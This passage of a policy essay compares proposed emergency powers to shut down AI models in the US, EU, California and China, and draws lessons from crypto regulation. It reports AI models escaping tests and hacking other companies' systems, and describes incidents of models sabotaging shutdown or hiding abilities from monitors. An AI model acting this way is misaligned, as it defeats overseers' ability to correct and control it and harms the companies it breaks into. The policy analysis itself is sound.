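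In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that if regulators learn about harms only by watching people use a technology, slowing its adoption also slows the learning. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it later. Adoption of Fable 5 seems reversible, because a company can withdraw a hosted model in an evening. The release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, and neither can damage that an attacker has already done with a hosted one. Releasing a model to a limited group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, lets officials learn from use while exposing fewer people to the danger.

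Waiting is useful only if governments use the time to prepare. India studied crypto for years and still has no law on exchanges. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay LawAI announced in April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well. They assume that this ability takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may have too little time left to prepare.

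Their approach would do more than either precaution or patience to improve a decision like the June one. Officials with their own testers and up-to-date results for rival models could have estimated *s* before the launch. The weakness is political, because it is hard to fund an agency preparing for an event that may not happen, and industry can use the promise of preparation to delay rules indefinitely.

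### Laws made in a crisis

If officials do act in a hurry, they are likely to make mistakes that may last. Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes this pattern in US financial law in four parts. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong. It therefore adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. The laws are bound to have flaws because markets keep changing. American checks and balances then make the laws very hard to repeal.

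Romano gives examples of laws that stayed in force long after critics wanted them changed. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from an expensive audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was 848 pages long and required 400 new rules, and within a year agencies had missed 104 of the deadlines. She thinks legislators delegate so much partly because they can then blame the agency if the policy fails.

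*How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) describes a proposal to give crisis laws an expiry date and require a review before renewal. The proposal would also let regulators grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale. Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, argue that expiry dates suit financial markets because the markets innovate faster than Congress revises its laws. AI changes even faster than financial markets do.

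*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes Romano's diagnosis. It argues that many kinds of event lead to financial laws, not only crises, and that the laws often contain new solutions. It also argues that a law depends on a fragile coalition that may break up even while Congress is still debating it. If a law has an expiry date, the coalition that passed it may no longer exist to renew it, even if the law turned out to be good.

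The crypto and AI record supports only part of Romano's argument. Officials did rely on existing rules, including a 1949 banking law, a 1946 securities test from a case about orange groves, and export rules designed for goods. But most of the American measures were easy to undo, as the reversals of the SEC's accounting bulletin and the 2023 AI order showed. Romano's worry about permanence applies mainly to acts of Congress, and Congress has passed almost none on AI safety.

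The next official can revoke an executive order with a signature, so the purpose of an expiry date would be to make the official who issued the order either present evidence for renewing it by a fixed day or let it lapse. The RBI never faced such a deadline. Renewal can become a formality if nobody outside the agency reads the evidence, so an expiry date works best when the official has to publish the reasons for renewing.

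## Emergency powers for AI: the proposals compared

Officials have so far taken AI models offline with laws written for something else, such as US export rules in June 2026 and privacy law in Italy in 2023. The June order and the summer's break-ins by AI agents led to several proposals for a power designed for this purpose. By early December 2026 the European Union had such a power in force, but the American versions were still bills, drafts and recommendations. Their prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, but AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

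### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others, as an online service or in a similar way, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

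These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down completely. DHS would also have to consider requiring them to prepare a range of milder steps:

- slowing the model or giving it less computing power
- disabling one of its capabilities
- moving work that depends on it to an earlier version or a backup system
- suspending it.

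DHS could issue an emergency order once it had consulted the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend is a covered incident if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or escapes control would also count, even if nobody was hurt. Nothing that happens during structured testing counts. The milder steps are meant for when there is evidence of a credible risk, but DHS could order them only after an incident, so until then the company would decide how to respond to that evidence.

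An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. DHS would have five days to answer, and if it did not, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's income from the model in 25 days, so companies would almost certainly obey an order before challenging it in court. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require DHS to lift one once the danger has passed.

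The bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the agent left the test when it entered another company's systems. The model's unreleased status would still be a problem, because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

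The bill is before the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. That looks unlikely, because a House committee chairman has said he expects no vote on AI legislation before then. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat from January, so he would be well placed to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict its models, Anthropic published a framework called *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). A 37-page draft law based on the framework leaked in October. The draft never mentions Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthony Cimino, who leads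 the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices.

Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's current law. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for 45 days at first. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

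*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains how the court would decide on a suspension. Commerce would need to make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public. D.C. Circuit judges gave the Pentagon considerable deference when they upheld its exclusion of Anthropic in September, four days before the last edit to the draft bill. Anthropic therefore had an obvious interest in the no-deference clause, though it may have chosen the wording before the ruling.

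Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on audits, disclosure and incident reporting that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. But he thinks Anthropic's draft has better rules on company security and on models that escape their test environments. The draft has no sponsor. Anthropic has promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

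### The Senate, California and a review agency

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Companies would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators had not published any text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Thune and Cruz will be in the minority from January, so any bill will need new leadership or a quick agreement.

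California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November for strengthening the state's AI law. Under these, the state would set safety standards for all AI developers, require independent tests during training and before release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that officials could shut down systems they "deem dangerous", a much looser test than any in the two federal texts.

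Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal law could still override any law California passes. Anthropic's draft would stop states from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, although Cimino has since said that states should have a role in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. In November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws.

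The June order led Rasser to propose an AI security review agency, set up by statute, with its own emergency powers, safeguards against industry influence and enough money to do the work. It would treat every developer alike, and allied governments would eventually accept one another's reviews. Officials could then check a report like Amazon's before acting on it.

### Powers in Europe and China

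Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If the test raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, broadly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU, the Commission can tell the company to reduce that risk. It can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

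Under the act, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear from the company afterwards. If a company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic's June dispute ended in a similar way, though Commerce had no published procedure. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month.

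China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft permits the kind of access that the US order cut off in June. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. The proposal is a permanent licensing system with an interim rule rather than an emergency power, but it would let officials hold back a new model before export.

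### The schemes side by side

Only three of the schemes have enough detail to compare point by point:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage | A breach of the rules, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Who decides | DHS | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The European Commission |
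| Evidence required | A finding that an incident occurred, with no stated standard of proof | A detailed case, which the judge decides without deference | For risk reduction, the Commission's own evaluation |
| Notice and hearing | None before the order | The case goes to court before any suspension | Normally at least ten working days, or a hearing afterwards if urgent |
| Range of measures | Cutting off some accounts, up to full shutdown | Suspension | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
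| Time limit | None | 45 days at first | None |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days | Built into the decision | EU courts |
| Route back to normal | A request to DHS within 48 hours, or a court win | The suspension runs out unless the court extends it | Binding commitments, or a court win |

Lawmakers or officials still have to settle much of the other four:

| | Trigger | Who decides | What they could do |
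|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Block a release |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | State officials | Order an immediate shutdown |
| Rasser's agency | A security concern about any frontier model | The agency | Impose proportionate emergency remedies |
| China's draft list | The export of a listed technology | The commerce ministry | Require a licence, or registration for now |

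The last row of the first table shows a weakness in the Kill Switch Act. A company that fixes the fault a week after the order would have missed the 48-hour deadline for asking DHS to reconsider. DHS could still lift the order, but it would not have to review the repair. The Commission could formally accept a remedy, and under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would presumably have to return to court to extend a suspension after 45 days.

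### One report under two schemes

Suppose that on day 1 an outside tester reports that a model already on sale can break into well-defended company networks once a user jailbreaks it. Nobody knows of a real attack. On day 10 criminals use the same method against a chain of hospitals, and by day 14 the damage has passed $100 million. The dates and the court's speed are invented, but the powers and deadlines come from the two American texts.

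| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DHS cannot order anything, because a test result is not an incident. It can demand the company's records | Commerce starts to prepare a court case |
| 8 | Users keep the model unless the company acts on its own | Commerce asks the court for a suspension |
| 10 | The hospitals are hit. Damage is still below the threshold, so DHS would have to argue that the model had escaped control | Commerce adds the attack to its case |
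| 12 | Users still have the model | The court suspends the model and all users lose it |
| 14 | Damage passes $100 million, and DHS issues an order | The suspension continues |
| 16 | Last day for the company to ask DHS to reconsider | The suspension continues |
| 21 | Last day for DHS to answer | The suspension continues |
| 57 | The order remains in force | The suspension ends unless the court extends it |
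| 74 | Last day for the company to go to court | Users have had the model back for 17 days |

The court's decision on day 12 could easily go the other way. Before the attack, Commerce could show that the model was able to break into networks, but not that anyone was about to use it to hurt 50 people. If judges read "imminent" strictly, they would reject a case based only on the tester's report. An attack on hospitals would make the case much easier, because patients could be hurt.

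DHS would have a different problem on day 10. The bill defines loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The developer surely did not intend an attack on hospitals, but the criminals operating the model did, so a court might decide either way on whether the attack counts as loss of control.

Users could lose less access under the Kill Switch Act than under Anthropic's draft. DHS could order the company to cut off the accounts behind the attack without affecting a law firm or a school. It could probably also order the company to disable a single capability. The bill describes that only as a step for companies to prepare, but its list of actions DHS may order is not exhaustive. A suspension under Anthropic's draft would take the model away from everyone for up to 45 days, even if the company fixed the fault on day 15, unless the judge agreed to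 end it early.

Neither scheme would stop the model in the first week, when a warning would be most useful. Officials who were worried enough could still use export controls, as they did in June. The Kill Switch Act would not change export law, and Cimino has said that Anthropic's draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Export controls would therefore remain the fastest tool, though they have the weakest safeguards. In Europe, the Commission could open its own evaluation on day 1 and use its urgent procedure if the results were bad, but its small AI safety unit would have to do the testing.

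### Objections and replies

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would shut down an AI system, what they would shut down and when they would be justified in doing so. California's plan is most open to this criticism, since "dangerous" could mean almost anything. The Kill Switch Act names the decision-maker and lists the possible actions, but its definition of loss of control requires no minimum harm, so read literally it could include an AI assistant that changed one safety setting without permission.

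One reply is that DHS's response would have to be proportionate, so it could not lawfully shut down a whole model over a trivial fault. CISA could do little to narrow the definition of an incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would decide which incidents the law covers, but the bill's text lets it revise only which companies and systems count. Congress could solve the problem more directly by requiring some actual or likely harm. Numerical thresholds are clear, but a government that must wait for ten deaths would act too late.

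People on several sides worry about political misuse of emergency powers, such as officials punishing a company they dislike. A judge has already found that the Pentagon did something similar to Anthropic. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of R Street, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, warned in June that arbitrary and unexplained controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the shutdown as a free-speech problem and wants the federal framework to protect expression more strongly. The draft bill that became the FRONTIER Act would only have had Commerce study the question.

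The Kill Switch Act offers modest protection against misuse. DHS must consult two officials, but both work for the same president, and its report to Congress has no deadline. Requiring officials to persuade a judge before they act protects companies much better. Misuse is also possible without a new law, since officials can already shut down a model without publishing their reasons, as the June order showed.

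Companies might also capture the process. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and would have no standards to meet, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". According to LawAI, the bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have put Commerce's AI testing centre in charge of the audits. Klobuchar also wants developers to work with government experts.

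Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, since a company's unchecked claims about a competitor's product can decide what the public may use. This is a good argument for government testers, but a new agency would not necessarily be independent. It would probably have to hire people from the companies it reviewed, because few others know how to test frontier models.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, thinks the bar in Anthropic's draft is too high. He points out that the judge must consider the harm from blocking a model but is not told to consider the harm from leaving it available, although the decision rule set out earlier weighs both. Judges would probably consider both anyway, since the case would be about an imminent catastrophe, but the instruction favours the company.

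*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cimino defends the approach. He wants courts to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, and to apply a meaningful standard, because the power to halt a model is substantial. Mowshowitz replies that AI accidents may be irreversible, so officials should take a model down first and argue about it later.

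Cimino's workplace comparison suggests a compromise. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the labor secretary can ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger. The judge can act before hearing from the employer, but an order issued without notice lasts at most five days. In the hospital example, a judge could have stopped the model on day 2 and heard both sides by day 7. If Commerce's case had turned out to be weak, users would have lost five days of access. This would work only if judges accepted a credible test result as enough for the first order and Commerce had lawyers and technical staff ready. A judge who hears only one side can also make mistakes, as the DEBT Box case showed.

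None of these powers could recall an open-weight model. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model as a service, not people running a downloaded copy. The EU can tell a company to withdraw an open-weight model, but copies would remain in use. China's draft exempts technology that is already public. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an August interview posted by his office, Lieu stressed that the "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without permission.

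He has a point about urgency, because the most capable models are closed and the open ones have recently been some months behind. A shutdown would give defenders some of those months to fix their software. It would help them little against attackers like those the NCSC observed in autumn 2026, who did not need the newest models. A power over hosted models is therefore most useful in the first weeks after a jump and becomes less useful as open models catch up.

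### Which features answer a crypto failure

Several of these features would have prevented specific mistakes in the crypto cases. The RBI had no evidence of harm to banks when it cut off crypto exchanges in 2018. Anthropic's draft would make officials present such evidence to a judge, and the EU act ties its risk-reduction measures to an evaluation. The RBI also had not considered anything milder, a mistake that the Kill Switch Act's range of steps could help to avoid. But neither American text would make officials record why a milder step would not be enough. Judge Lin faulted Hegseth for not recording this when he excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts.

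A 45-day limit would have forced the RBI to defend its order before Zebpay closed its exchange. Of the three detailed schemes, only Anthropic's draft has such a limit, which works as a sunset clause. The Kill Switch Act sets deadlines for the company and for DHS but none for the court. If a case took as long as the Indian one, the company would gain little by winning.

The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to tell users about an order and how it might affect them. A duty to notify would have only partly solved Discidium's problem with its bank. The option of moving customers to an earlier model is more useful, because hospitals and software firms could keep working while engineers repaired the newer one.

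Fixed thresholds for size and revenue would let companies know in advance whether the law applied to them, whereas American crypto exchanges often had to wait for a lawsuit to find out. The Senate's proposed duty of care could create similar uncertainty if Congress does not say what a careful developer must do. Regulators and courts would have to settle that case by case, as they did with the 1946 test for investment contracts.

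Other features have no real precedent in crypto. No government could require an off switch for bitcoin. Crypto regulators also never dealt with a product that might hide its abilities from them, which the Kill Switch Act treats as a reason to intervene. Crypto also offers no real precedent for rules on containing a model during testing, or for California's proposed limit on AI systems that design their successors. The crypto cases cannot show how well officials would use these powers, or how often they would be wrong.
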